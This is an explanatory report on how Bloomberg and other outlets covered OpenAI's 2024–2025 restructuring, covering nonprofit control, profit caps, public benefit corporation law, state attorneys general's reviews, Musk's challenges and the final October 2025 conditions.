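# Bloomberg's reporting on OpenAI's restructuring, 2024 to 2025

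## What was OpenAI's structure, and what does Bloomberg's coverage consist of?

OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit research organization, and the nonprofit's board kept authority over the business that developed under it. In 2024 OpenAI's leaders sought to end the board's control so they could raise more money. Former employees, nonprofit groups and the co-founder Elon Musk objected, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states, examined the plan. OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. The revised deal went through that October, when Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a formal statement of no objection, which the Delaware Department of Justice announced in *Delaware secures structural reform and action on safety from global AI leader* (2025).

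Bloomberg, the financial news company, covered OpenAI's restructuring from its first months to its last. In *OpenAI Restructure Paves Way for IPO and AI Spending Spree* (2025), published the day after the deal closed, Bloomberg wrote that OpenAI had hoped for a "relatively straightforward process". The process was far from straightforward, and understanding why requires knowing what OpenAI was trying to change.

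### A charity in charge of a business

*The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* (Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz, 2024) describes the original organization as a tax-exempt Delaware charity. Its legal purpose was to research, develop and distribute artificial intelligence that would benefit the public. By 2019 its board had concluded that gifts and grants would not pay for this work. OpenAI (2019) announced that it would need billions of dollars for computing and staff and had created a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, to raise the money.

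OpenAI LP was a limited partnership, in which a general partner runs the business and limited partners invest without running it. The nonprofit acted as general partner through OpenAI GP LLC, a small company it owned and controlled. Investors and employees were the limited partners. The partnership held a majority stake in a subsidiary, OpenAI LLC, and Microsoft, later OpenAI's largest backer, held a minority stake. OpenAI GP LLC also managed the subsidiary, so the nonprofit's board had final authority at every level.

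OpenAI had investors and employees sign agreements that the mission came first, even if that meant losing some or all of their financial stake. Only a minority of directors could hold such stakes, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict, such as payouts.

In June 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Bloomberg, "The board can fire me, I think that's important" (quoted in Guest and Meaker, 2023, *Sam Altman's Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*). The board fired him on November 17 of that year. Confino (2023), writing in Fortune, attributed the firing to the unusual power of directors who did not answer to shareholders. Microsoft had committed billions but could not tell them what to do.

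The firing lasted five days. Of about 770 employees, 745 signed a letter threatening to leave, Microsoft offered Altman a job, and on November 22 he returned as chief executive. Only one of the four directors who had removed him, Adam D'Angelo, kept a seat. Aprill and colleagues point out that the employees had a financial interest in a business then worth $80 billion to $90 billion, which makes their letter weaker evidence of what was good for the charity. The episode is relevant to every later report about "nonprofit control" because the board had the legal power to remove Altman and used it, but could not keep him out when staff and investors wanted him back.

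### The profit cap

OpenAI called itself a "capped-profit" company because its 2019 structure limited what investors could earn. First-round investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, and only returns above that would go to the nonprofit. In an example TechCrunch gave at the time, an investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If that investor's share of the profits eventually came to $3 billion, the other $2 billion would go to the nonprofit.

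OpenAI negotiated the cap separately with each investor, so the figure of 100 was not a general rule, and it expected lower multiples in later rounds. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft was not part of the first round. Zach Stein-Perlman, who collected the public evidence in *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, cites a remark by Altman in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits now", and press reports from 2023 that caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025. He concludes that OpenAI was better described as a company that tended to negotiate caps than as a "capped-profit company".

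Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023, which emerged as evidence in Musk's lawsuit, contained a target of $92 billion on about $13 billion invested, or roughly seven times the money. California Insider gives the memo's term, "target redemption amount", and GeekWire reported that a footnote provided for a 20% annual increase from 2025. The press had reported the same increase for the caps on investors' returns, so the $92 billion was probably Microsoft's cap as well as its target. Four such increases would raise the cap to about $190 billion, and the nonprofit would have a claim only on returns above that amount.

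Investors disliked the arrangement. In December 2024 OpenAI's board wrote that investors wanted "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". OpenAI called replacing the capped rights with ordinary shares a "recapitalization".

### Control, shares and mission

OpenAI chose a public benefit corporation (PBC), a type of for-profit company, as the vehicle for those shares. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires a PBC's directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the specific public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation.

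Only shareholders who together hold at least 2% of the shares can sue to enforce that balancing duty. The stated benefit does not give the directors any duty to members of the public. At the $157 billion at which Bloomberg valued OpenAI in late 2024, a 2% holding would have been worth more than $3 billion. In a company listed on a stock exchange, $2 million of shares is enough. The company must report to shareholders every two years on its progress on the public benefit, but it need not publish the report unless its own certificate or bylaws require it.

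Courts had not ruled on these duties when OpenAI restructured. Delaware's Court of Chancery first did so on July 29, 2026, in a dispute over a financing that would take two investors from about 25% of a PBC to nearly 85%. Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, report that the court dismissed the shareholders' claims. The court held that PBC directors must balance all three interests in a sale of control, whereas directors of an ordinary corporation must seek the best price for shareholders. It also applied a provision that protects directors whose decision is informed, disinterested and not plainly irrational. PBC status therefore gives directors room to put the mission ahead of profit but nearly as much room to do the reverse, so a great deal depends on who picks them.

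News reports often fail to distinguish control of OpenAI from ownership of its shares and from its mission. Control here means the nonprofit board's power to direct the business, including by choosing its directors. Ownership of shares is a claim on the company's value, and the mission is a statement of purpose. Any one of the three can exist without the others. Before 2025 the nonprofit controlled every part of OpenAI, yet Aprill and colleagues, who had studied the structure closely, did not know what ownership share its general-partner company held. Under the December 2024 plan, the nonprofit would have held a large block of shares in a company with a public mission but would have lost control of that company.

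A company's mission alone gives little indication of who can hold the company to it. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares the mission statements of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, all of which promise to benefit humanity. Google DeepMind belongs to an ordinary listed corporation, while Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC). OpenAI writes in *Our structure* that its new company "is required to advance its stated mission". The general duty in the Delaware Code is weaker, because it requires balancing the mission against other interests.

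Bloomberg's shorthand sometimes blurred the distinction between OpenAI's nonprofit and its for-profit subsidiary. An explanatory article from May 2025, *OpenAI Wants to Create a PBC. What Does That Mean?*, began with OpenAI's "effort to convert from a nonprofit into a more traditional moneymaking business". The subsidiary had been a for-profit company since 2019, and the nonprofit was always going to remain a nonprofit. Bloomberg was more exact a year later, reporting in *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* that the subsidiary had become a public benefit corporation (PBC) and the nonprofit had taken the name OpenAI Foundation.

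### What Bloomberg published

Most of the coverage consists of news reports by Shirin Ghaffary, Dina Bass, Malathi Nayak and others. Some broke news from private discussions, while others covered what OpenAI had just announced. For example, *OpenAI considers morphing into a for-profit business that risks triggering Elon Musk* (Ghaffary, 2024), which Fortune reprinted, is based almost entirely on a post by OpenAI's board and adds that Bloomberg had reported the plan earlier. Bloomberg Law, the company's legal news service, covered formal steps such as the petition to California's attorney general, in *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025). Bloomberg also published QuickTakes, short explanatory articles that it revises as events develop, and Matt Levine's opinion column, Money Stuff.

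Bloomberg's descriptions of the same event could differ by format. When OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control, Bloomberg's news report, which Mint reprinted as *OpenAI Shifts Back to Nonprofit Control* (2025), described the company as "backtracking". Levine's column *OpenAI Will Get A Bit More Normal* (2025), published a day after the announcement, began by distinguishing the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, the company that does the work, and the investors with various claims on future profits. Both descriptions are accurate, because OpenAI had retreated on control but was still moving toward a conventional share structure.

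The reports that broke news relied on "people familiar with the matter", Bloomberg's phrase for unnamed sources who know of private discussions. Its editors have long been wary of the phrase. In a memo that Gawker published in *Bloomberg Boss Lectures Businessweek Newbies*, Matthew Winkler, then Bloomberg's editor-in-chief, told staff that such sourcing is more credible when the reporter says how many people there are and how they know. Another editor, Susan Goldberg, reminded reporters in a memo obtained by Talking Biz News that the house style guide forbids quoting anonymous sources directly. Reporters must paraphrase them, so readers cannot judge a source's exact words.

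Bloomberg's November 2024 report on OpenAI's talks with regulators, which Pakistan Today reprinted as *OpenAI in regulator talks to become for-profit company*, draws on anonymous sources, a letter and named sources. Two people familiar with the matter described early talks with California. One person recounted what Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, had told a staff meeting. The evidence of Delaware's interest was a letter from its attorney general dated October 9. Bret Taylor, the chairman of the nonprofit's board, said on the record that the nonprofit would receive "full value" for its stake, and a named lawyer in private practice explained why the review might take a long time.

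Two people giving the same account is decent evidence that talks were under way, and the Delaware letter makes it more likely. Readers cannot tell whether the two learned of the talks independently, which side they were on or what they hoped to gain by speaking. Named sources can have interests too. Taylor, for example, was an interested party when he promised "full value".

Even a well-sourced report of a plan can't establish that the plan will be carried out. In September 2024, Reuters cited people familiar with the matter in reporting that OpenAI's nonprofit would give up control. Capital Brief's summary of that report noted that lawyers and shareholders were still working through the details. OpenAI confirmed the substance of the plan in December but abandoned its central feature, the end of nonprofit control, in May 2025. The Reuters report was right about what OpenAI intended in September.

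### One explanation, three versions

Bloomberg published at least three versions of its QuickTake on public benefit corporations in 2025, and their openings reflect changes in OpenAI's restructuring plan. On May 8, Bloomberg wrote that OpenAI had decided "to partly walk back its plan" after months of public pressure. The nonprofit would continue to oversee the business, but the opening gave no figure for the nonprofit's shares.

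By September 12, Bloomberg's opening no longer mentioned the retreat. In the September version, Bloomberg wrote that OpenAI was "getting closer" to becoming a more traditional company after months of "back-and-forth with regulators and stakeholders", and that the nonprofit would receive more than $100 billion in equity. Taylor (2025) had announced that figure on September 11 in *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC*, and Bloomberg had reported it overnight in *OpenAI Realignment to Give Nonprofit Over $100 Billion Stake* (2025).

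The November 10 version has a new title, *OpenAI Is Creating a PBC. What Does That Mean?* (2025). OpenAI had now "completed the process", and the stake was worth roughly $130 billion. Bloomberg marked this headline "(Correct)", its label for a corrected article, but the public text does not show what the error was. Levine's December column, *OpenAI Will Own Some Users* (2025), has the same label, also without a public explanation.

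The sentence saying that the nonprofit continues to "oversee" the business hardly changed across the three versions. OpenAI (2025) had used the stronger phrase "overseen and controlled" in its May announcement, and "controlled" is the word with legal weight. A reader who saw only the openings would learn how the nonprofit's shares grew from an unstated amount to $130 billion, but much less about what the nonprofit could make the company do.

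### Main dates

- September 2024: Reuters reports a plan to end nonprofit control, as CalMatters (2025) later recounted.
- November 2024: Bloomberg reports early talks between OpenAI and California's attorney general.
- December 27, 2024: OpenAI publishes its plan for a PBC in which the nonprofit would hold shares.
- May 5, 2025: OpenAI announces that the nonprofit will keep control.
- September 11, 2025: Taylor puts the nonprofit's planned stake at more than $100 billion.
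- October 28, 2025: Delaware issues its statement of no objection, and OpenAI announces the new structure.

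## What did Bloomberg report about the 2024 plan to end nonprofit control?

In the autumn of 2024, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was discussing becoming a public benefit corporation (PBC), that Altman might receive a 7% stake, and that the nonprofit would keep a substantial holding. Bloomberg said much less about who would control the company. Reuters reported on September 25 that the nonprofit's board would lose control, but Bloomberg did not say this directly in its articles of September 26, November 5 or December 27.

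### A fundraising that depended on the restructuring

OpenAI's fundraising made its structure an urgent issue. On September 11, Bloomberg (2024) reported that the company was in talks to raise $6.5 billion at a valuation of $150 billion, not counting the new money. A sale of existing shares earlier that year had valued it at $86 billion. OpenAI closed the round on October 2, raising $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion, which was essentially the same valuation with the investment included.

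Bloomberg's article on the closing of the funding round, which the Los Angeles Times reprinted as *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in funds at $157-billion valuation* (2024), reported how much several investors contributed. Thrive Capital, the venture capital firm that led the round, invested $1.3 billion, Microsoft about $750 million, Tiger Global $350 million, and Altimeter at least $250 million.

The profit cap was only one reason investors wanted ordinary shares. In *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission*, OpenAI (2024) acknowledged that its board could not "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission". Fortune (2024) also noted that investors would get none of the financial benefit if OpenAI built artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

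By September 14, Reuters' *OpenAI's stunning $150 billion valuation hinges on upending corporate structure* (2024) had reported that the new investment would probably be in convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. The valuation depended on OpenAI changing its structure and removing the profit cap. If OpenAI failed to make these changes, it would have to renegotiate the price at which the notes became shares, probably downward.

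On September 26, Axios' *OpenAI weighs shift to for-profit structure as it finalizes funding deal* (2024) added that investors could ask for their money back if the changes did not come within two years. The New York Times was the first to describe the condition as a debt term. On November 5, Ghaffary and Nayak's *OpenAI moves a step closer to shift to for-profit company* (2024) in Bloomberg, citing the Times, reported that the new funding could become debt if OpenAI did not restructure within two years.

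These accounts probably describe the same arrangement. A note that has not turned into shares is still a loan, so its holder can seek repayment or accept a lower price. Repaying the $6.6 billion would have been hard for OpenAI because it was nearly twice the company's projected 2024 revenue of $3.7 billion, and OpenAI also expected to lose about $5 billion that year. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, cited these projections from documents seen by The New York Times.

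It is less clear what OpenAI had to do to satisfy the investors. Reuters named the structure and the cap, while Axios wrote of "governance changes". Neither report makes clear whether investors could insist on an end to nonprofit control or only on uncapped shares. OpenAI finished the restructuring in October 2025, about eleven months before the two-year deadline. Fortune (2025) reported that the new company "remains controlled by the nonprofit foundation".

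### Who reported what first

Fortune reported the plan on September 13, before Reuters did, in *Sam Altman told OpenAI staff the company's non-profit corporate structure will change* (Hays, 2024). According to two people familiar with a company-wide meeting, Altman told employees that OpenAI would move away from nonprofit control, probably in 2025, but gave no details of what would replace it.

Reuters reported the details in *OpenAI to remove non-profit control and give Sam Altman equity, sources say* (2024). OpenAI's business would become a benefit corporation that the nonprofit's board no longer controlled, and the nonprofit would own a minority stake. Altman would receive equity for the first time, though Reuters wrote that the amount was unclear. Semafor's *OpenAI to restructure as for-profit, giving Sam Altman equity stake* (2024) condensed this into a few lines the same evening, opening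 with the end of the nonprofit board's control.

In an article that InvestmentNews reprinted as *OpenAI weighs shift to for-profit entity, 7% stake for Sam Altman* (2024), Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was discussing giving Altman a 7% stake and becoming a public benefit corporation. It cited people familiar with the matter, one of whom said the transition had no timeline yet. Bloomberg credited Reuters with the earlier report on both the restructuring and the equity.

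*OpenAI Discusses Giving Altman 7% Stake in For-Profit Shift* (2024), in the version on Bloomberg Law, is marked "(4)" in its headline to show that it is the fourth update. Much of the article is about the resignation of Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, which she had announced the day before. On the nonprofit's future, Bloomberg offered only a spokesperson's statement that it "will continue to exist", which was true but left open whether it would control anything.

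Bloomberg gave other outlets less credit in its later articles. In November and December, it described the PBC plan as something it had previously reported, and it did not mention Reuters. Reuters had written about discussions of a benefit corporation by September 14, and even then said it was confirming other media reports.

### The 7% stake

A 7% stake in OpenAI at a $150 billion valuation would have been worth $10.5 billion, more than outside investors were putting in altogether. Bloomberg, citing its own Billionaires Index, reported that the stake could add more than $10 billion to Altman's fortune. That figure depended on the valuation, which in turn depended on the restructuring. Bloomberg also warned that the stake was still under negotiation and "could change or not materialize".

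A 7% stake was ordinary for a founder. *Why investors want startup founders to own equity* (Goldman, Hays and Kopytoff, 2024) quoted a pay consultant who put the median at around 6.5% for male founders whose companies had raised more than $90 million. Mark Zuckerberg held 28.2% of Facebook when it filed to go public. Investors like a chief executive to hold shares because the executive then gains or loses along with them. A source told Fortune that OpenAI's investors were "pushing hard" for Altman to hold a stake and that he was resisting.

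The proposal was unusual because Altman had a history of refusing equity. He told a Senate hearing in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI and did the work because he loved it. According to Reuters, he had also said that the board needed a majority of directors without a financial stake. That second reason would have mattered much less once the nonprofit's board stopped running the business.

Altman responded to the report at a staff meeting on September 26. According to one person who attended, he said that talk of a "giant equity stake" was "just not true" and that there were "no current plans". CNBC reported this in an article that NBC Boston carried as *Sam Altman tells OpenAI staff there's no plan*. Altman and Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, told the meeting that investors had raised concerns about his lack of equity. Quartz, citing The Information, reported that he called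 the 7% report "ludicrous" and said the figure was too high.

Taylor, the nonprofit's chairman, told CNBC on the record that the board had discussed whether to pay Altman in equity, but that "no specific figures have been discussed nor have any decisions been made".

Taylor confirmed that the board had discussed equity for Altman, as Bloomberg had reported, so the dispute was only over the size of the stake. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *Sam Altman denies reports he will get a gargantuan equity stake*, wrote that Altman's remarks contradicted the reports of a 7% stake, but investors, lawyers or executives could have discussed a number that had not reached the board. Bloomberg did not say who took part in the discussions, so readers could not check.

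Bloomberg repeated in its October 2 article on the funding round that OpenAI had discussed equity for Altman that could be worth more than $10 billion. The Los Angeles Times reprint does not give the 7% figure or mention Altman's denial, so readers could not tell from it that the amount was in dispute.

Altman did not get the stake. The best evidence is his testimony in Musk's lawsuit, which Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) covered on May 12, more than six months after the restructuring closed. Bloomberg wrote that Altman had repeatedly said he had no direct stake. In court he confirmed an indirect interest through Y Combinator, the startup incubator he once ran. The Mendocino Voice reported that Musk's lawyer challenged him for leaving that interest out of his 2023 Senate testimony.

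Altman gave the same account to Vanity Fair in an interview published in October 2026. Dina (2026), in *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second*, quotes him calling his holding a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure". He now called refusing equity a mistake, because people found it hard to understand and trusted him less for it. Investors had raised a similar concern in 2024.

No public OpenAI filing yet confirms Altman's holdings. A company preparing to list its shares must eventually publish what its executives own, but *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork* (Wheatley, 2026) reported that OpenAI submitted its papers confidentially in June 2026. In September, Altman ruled out a listing that year, according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026* (Revell, 2026).

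The sums involved were much larger by the time the restructuring closed. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from Not For Private Gain, a group critical of the deal, puts the nonprofit's $130 billion holding at 26% of the company, which implies that the whole company was worth $500 billion. Seven percent of that would be $35 billion.

Bloomberg correctly reported that equity for Altman was under discussion and cautioned that he might not receive any. It is still unknown whether anyone with authority proposed giving him 7%.

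### What Kwon told the staff

About six weeks after the late-September staff meeting, Ghaffary and Nayak reported that Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had told employees there that a public benefit corporation would let OpenAI keep its social mission while operating as a for-profit business. A nonprofit arm would remain and own a "material amount" of the company.

In business, "material" means large enough to matter to someone making a decision. It has no fixed percentage, so Kwon's phrase would have fitted any of the following amounts. Not For Private Gain cites a figure of about $30 billion reported in January 2025, which it calculates as 9% to 19% of the company, depending on the valuation. The nonprofit's final holding was 26%. By the end of 2025, it had $140.2 billion in equity and another $26.8 billion in rights to shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167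 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*.

The phrase also made the exchange look simpler than it was. Not For Private Gain, relying on reporting from 2023, puts the nonprofit's earlier equity at about 2%, so almost any settlement would have increased its shareholding. But the nonprofit also had a claim on profits above the cap and control of the business. Kwon's remarks, as Bloomberg relayed them, were about the nonprofit's future ownership and didn't mention what it would give up.

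### The December plan

OpenAI's board published its plan on December 27, in the post that acknowledged investors' complaints. The existing for-profit would become a Delaware PBC with ordinary shares and OpenAI's mission as its stated public benefit. The nonprofit would exchange its interest for shares in the PBC, at a fair valuation set by independent financial advisers. The board wrote that the PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", while the nonprofit would hire its own staff for charitable projects in fields such as health care, education and science.

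Bloomberg's article that day covered most of this accurately. Ghaffary reported the PBC, the shares, the independent valuation and the board's argument that OpenAI needed more capital than it had imagined. She also reported the charitable projects but left out the clause about control, which was in the same sentence of the post.

Ghaffary never wrote that the nonprofit would lose control of the for-profit, but a careful reader could have inferred it. Ghaffary wrote that the nonprofit "currently" controlled the for-profit, and that under the proposal it would hold a "significant interest" in the form of shares. The inference takes some knowledge of corporate law and isn't certain, because a large enough block of shares, or shares with special voting rights, can give their holder control of a company.

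Some of the vagueness came from OpenAI itself. It said the PBC would "run and control" operations, but any corporation's board runs its business, so this does not settle who would choose the PBC's directors. OpenAI also did not give a percentage for the nonprofit's shares or describe their voting rights. The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024) reported that Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of AI policy, immediately complained that the plan did not explain how voting rights would be distributed. Not For Private Gain later read OpenAI's post as leaving the nonprofit with no more power than any minority shareholder.

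That reading is more natural, since the post gives the business to the PBC and only charitable work to the nonprofit. It also agrees with what Altman had told employees in September and what Reuters' sources had said. By December Bloomberg had the post and both of those published accounts, and could have reported that OpenAI planned to end nonprofit control. Fortune's article on the plan said that the limits on investors' returns and the exception for AGI would probably change too, a consequence that Ghaffary's article did not mention.

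## What did the attorneys general and outside opponents do, and how did Bloomberg report it?

OpenAI's board could adopt a restructuring plan, but the attorneys general of Delaware and California could each go to court to stop it. Both spent more than a year on the matter and, in October 2025, let a revised plan proceed with conditions. Bloomberg reported in November 2024 that OpenAI was in talks with California. It followed Axios in reporting Delaware's involvement and The Wall Street Journal in reporting Delaware's plan to hire a bank.

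### Why two states had a say

Delaware had a say because OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation. Under state law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice identified OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity", a group too large to supervise the board directly in practice.

California had a say in the restructuring because OpenAI operates and holds charitable assets there. The agreement that the California Attorney General's Office (2025) signed with OpenAI on October 27, 2025 cites a state law on the supervision of charities. That law makes the attorney general responsible for protecting charitable assets, including those of out-of-state nonprofits that do business in California.

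OpenAI had earlier left itself room to dispute this. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a May 15 letter to California, the company's lawyers declined to argue about the scope of the attorney general's authority or which state's law applied while the two sides were cooperating. OpenAI then signed the October agreement, which names its nonprofit as one that the California law covers.

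Both states enforce the rule that charitable assets must keep serving their purpose. A nonprofit can exchange its property, but it must get fair value in return and put that value to charitable use.

The attorneys general supervise charities, so they had authority over OpenAI's business only to the extent that the nonprofit controlled it. Not For Private Gain (2025) made this point in a letter to both officials that May. If the nonprofit's board lost power over the business, the attorneys general would too, and only shareholders could act if the new company's directors neglected the mission.

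### The talks and the valuation

Ghaffary and Nayak reported on November 5, 2024, that regulators would probably scrutinize how OpenAI valued its intellectual property, such as ChatGPT. Daren Shaver, a partner at the San Francisco law firm Hanson Bridgett, told them, "It's not as simple as just turning off your nonprofit status." Shaver said the California process typically takes a couple of months for an ordinary nonprofit. OpenAI's could take much longer because the value of its assets had to go to a charitable cause, and its main asset was intellectual property.

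Intellectual property of this kind has no market price, and its value depends on profits that may never come. At OpenAI's valuation of $157 billion, setting the nonprofit's share even five percentage points too low would have shifted almost $8 billion from the charity to the other shareholders. Shaver was right about the length of the review, which lasted almost another year.

Delaware Attorney General Jennings had already written to OpenAI on October 9, as Axios' *OpenAI's for-profit plan questioned by Delaware Attorney General* reported later that month. She wrote that her office needed to review the terms before any deal closed, and that charitable assets should not pass to private interests "without due consideration". She was responding to September 2024 news reports that OpenAI might become a for-profit company, so the coverage helped start the official review.

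Bloomberg added that Jennings wanted lawyers in her fraud and consumer protection division to examine the plan. It did not mention Axios, and it presented Taylor's promise of "full value" for the nonprofit as a statement to Bloomberg News, although Axios had printed the same wording in October. The talks with California, Shaver's explanation and Kwon's remarks to staff were the new material in Bloomberg's article.

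It is unclear how preliminary those talks were. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (October 2025), California Attorney General Rob Bonta said his office had been investigating for "the last year and a half". That would mean the investigation began around April 2024, about seven months before Bloomberg described the talks as preliminary. Bonta may have been speaking loosely, or his office may have begun its inquiries before OpenAI began to negotiate.

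In May 2025, Bloomberg Law's *Delaware AG Seeking Bank to Advise on OpenAI Restructuring* (2025) reported that Jennings planned to hire an investment bank to help her office value OpenAI's assets independently, so that she did not have to rely on advisers OpenAI had chosen. The article cited one person familiar with the matter and credited The Wall Street Journal with the earlier report.

Jennings's office later confirmed that it had hired a bank, Moelis & Company, and outside lawyers, but its announcement of the outcome gives no figure from Moelis. In California's agreement, the attorney general's office says it relied on the deal being financially fair to the nonprofit, but it does not show the calculation. Without these figures, outsiders cannot check the states' assessment of the price.

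### Musk's lawsuit and bid

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, arguing that it had abandoned the charitable purpose for which he had given about $44 million. That November he asked a federal court to block the restructuring. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said in February 2025 that his claim of irreparable harm was "a stretch", but in May she allowed claims of fraud and unjust enrichment to go forward.

Musk also tried to involve California. He named Bonta in the lawsuit, and MLex's *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit* (2025) reported that Bonta asked to be dismissed. In April, Bonta's office, which was examining the restructuring itself, refused Musk's application for relator status, which would have let him sue on the state's behalf.

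In February 2025 Musk offered to buy the nonprofit for $97.4 billion, more than three times the roughly $30 billion that the press had reported in January as the nonprofit's likely stake. The two figures measure different things, because Musk would have acquired control of OpenAI and buyers normally pay extra for control. But the public offer still made it harder to defend a low valuation.

OpenAI called the bid a pretext for disrupting its fundraising. Its lawyers also told California that the bid was irrelevant because the nonprofit was not giving up control. That was a good argument by May 15 but would have been much weaker under the December 2024 plan.

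The bid may have given OpenAI a reason to keep the nonprofit in charge. Not For Private Gain cites a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, possibly to fend off a hostile takeover.

### The April petitions and OpenAI's reply

On April 9, 2025, a group of California nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to stop the restructuring. Bloomberg Law covered the petition. The petitioners wanted OpenAI's charitable assets independently valued and transferred to charities with no ties to the company.

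On April 17, former OpenAI employees, academics and others published a separate open letter under the name Not For Private Gain. They asked both attorneys general to intervene and listed six safeguards in the existing structure that the plan would weaken or remove. The most important was that profit came second to the mission.

In a May 15 letter answering the April 9 petition, OpenAI's lawyers argued that the nonprofit was not converting into anything. They said it would appoint the public benefit corporation's directors, and that a sale or a change of mission would require the nonprofit's consent. A freelance journalist obtained the letter and described it in Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*.

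The lawyers said the charitable assets were mainly the nonprofit's financial interests in the for-profit business. In 2019 the nonprofit had received a capped stake in return for property it transferred, at a value based on an independent appraisal. It also had a claim on profits above the caps. By their account, no charitable property had ever gone to private owners.

This defends the 2019 deal better than the 2025 one. If the nonprofit's main assets were its claims on future profits, then the 2025 exchange of those claims for ordinary shares needed a fair price, and the letter gives no value for either the claims or the shares.

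The petitioners had also accused OpenAI of violating its tax-exempt status by enriching employees and investors. OpenAI replied that nonprofits may pursue their missions through for-profit companies they control, and cited the Mozilla Foundation, whose subsidiary makes the Firefox browser. The comparison is imperfect because the foundation owns all of its subsidiary, while outside investors hold most of the financial interest in OpenAI.

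Obsolete found other weaknesses in the arguments of OpenAI's lawyers. The lawyers faulted the petitioners for saying that the company planned to eliminate nonprofit control, but that had been the plan on April 9. They also mentioned Musk nearly 20 times and suggested that critics were repeating competitors' arguments. Not For Private Gain told Obsolete that it had received no money from Musk or any other competitor.

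The lawyers also wrote in the letter that the nonprofit could dismiss the PBC's directors "at any time, for any reason". Ghaffary had reported for Bloomberg on May 6 that OpenAI had not decided whether the nonprofit would have this power.

According to the letter, many potential investors had declined to join recent funding rounds because of OpenAI's structure. Obsolete saw a contradiction with another Bloomberg report, which had described the October 2024 round as "oversubscribed". Both statements can be true, since a round is oversubscribed whenever willing investors offer more than the company wants. OpenAI also had a reason to emphasize the refusals, because they supported its case for changing its structure.

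Not For Private Gain also objected that the power to dismiss directors would not ensure that the mission came first. A PBC's directors have the same balancing duty whoever appoints them, so if the nonprofit dismissed directors for favoring profit, their replacements might make the same choice. The group therefore asked the states to have OpenAI write the priority of the mission into the PBC's certificate of incorporation, as it had done in the for-profit subsidiary's operating agreement.

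### The conditions of October 2025

The states gave the group part of what it wanted. On safety and security issues, the PBC's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. On all other issues, such as prices or lobbying, they must balance the two.

The nonprofit keeps a Safety and Security Committee that can halt a model's release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair may attend the PBC's board meetings but may not sit on the board. The first chair under the new structure was Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. Some of the committee's powers come from a September 2024 board resolution, which Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to publish.

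The nonprofit's control of the PBC depends on a special class of shares called Class N. While the nonprofit holds these shares, it alone appoints the PBC's directors, and it can remove them. The PBC needs the nonprofit's written approval to change the mission, sell the company or issue most new shares that carry votes for directors. Only the nonprofit's board can decide to give up the Class N shares.

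The nonprofit must notify California's attorney general at least 21 days before agreeing to a change of control, a change to the PBC's mission or a reduction in its own rights. This requirement is weaker than a veto, but it gives the attorney general time to go to court.

The PBC must also give the nonprofit reasonable access to its research, technology and staff free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. The PBC must publish a report on its mission every year, which Delaware law alone would not have required, and its senior managers must be available to meet California's officials every quarter.

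Some of the conditions are weaker than they sound. Bonta announced that OpenAI would "remain right here in California", but the agreement makes this subject to the directors' legal duties and provides for 21 days' notice of a move. OpenAI also agreed to "continue" reducing risks to teenagers, but the agreement sets no standard for how much.

Bonta had raised that subject in an interview with Bloomberg five weeks earlier. In Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025), he said he was "encouraged" by a recent talk with Altman in which they discussed a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT had guided a teenager to suicide. The interview is evidence that child safety was on Bonta's mind during the review, although he had reasons to raise it that were unrelated to the restructuring.

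### How the opponents judged the deal

Not For Private Gain called the result a substantial improvement on the December 2024 plan but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. The group gave a mixed assessment of its six safeguards.

| Safeguard in the old structure | Position after October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Profit comes second to the mission | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Leaders have a duty to the mission that attorneys general can enforce | Applies to the nonprofit's directors and the powers they kept |
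| Investors' returns have a cap, and the nonprofit gets the rest | Gone, though the nonprofit has a larger shareholding |
| Most directors are independent | Remains, but the PBC's board judges who is independent |
| AGI belongs to the nonprofit | Gone |
| OpenAI will stop competing with, and assist, a safety-conscious project close to building AGI | Remains in OpenAI's charter, but not in the PBC's certificate |

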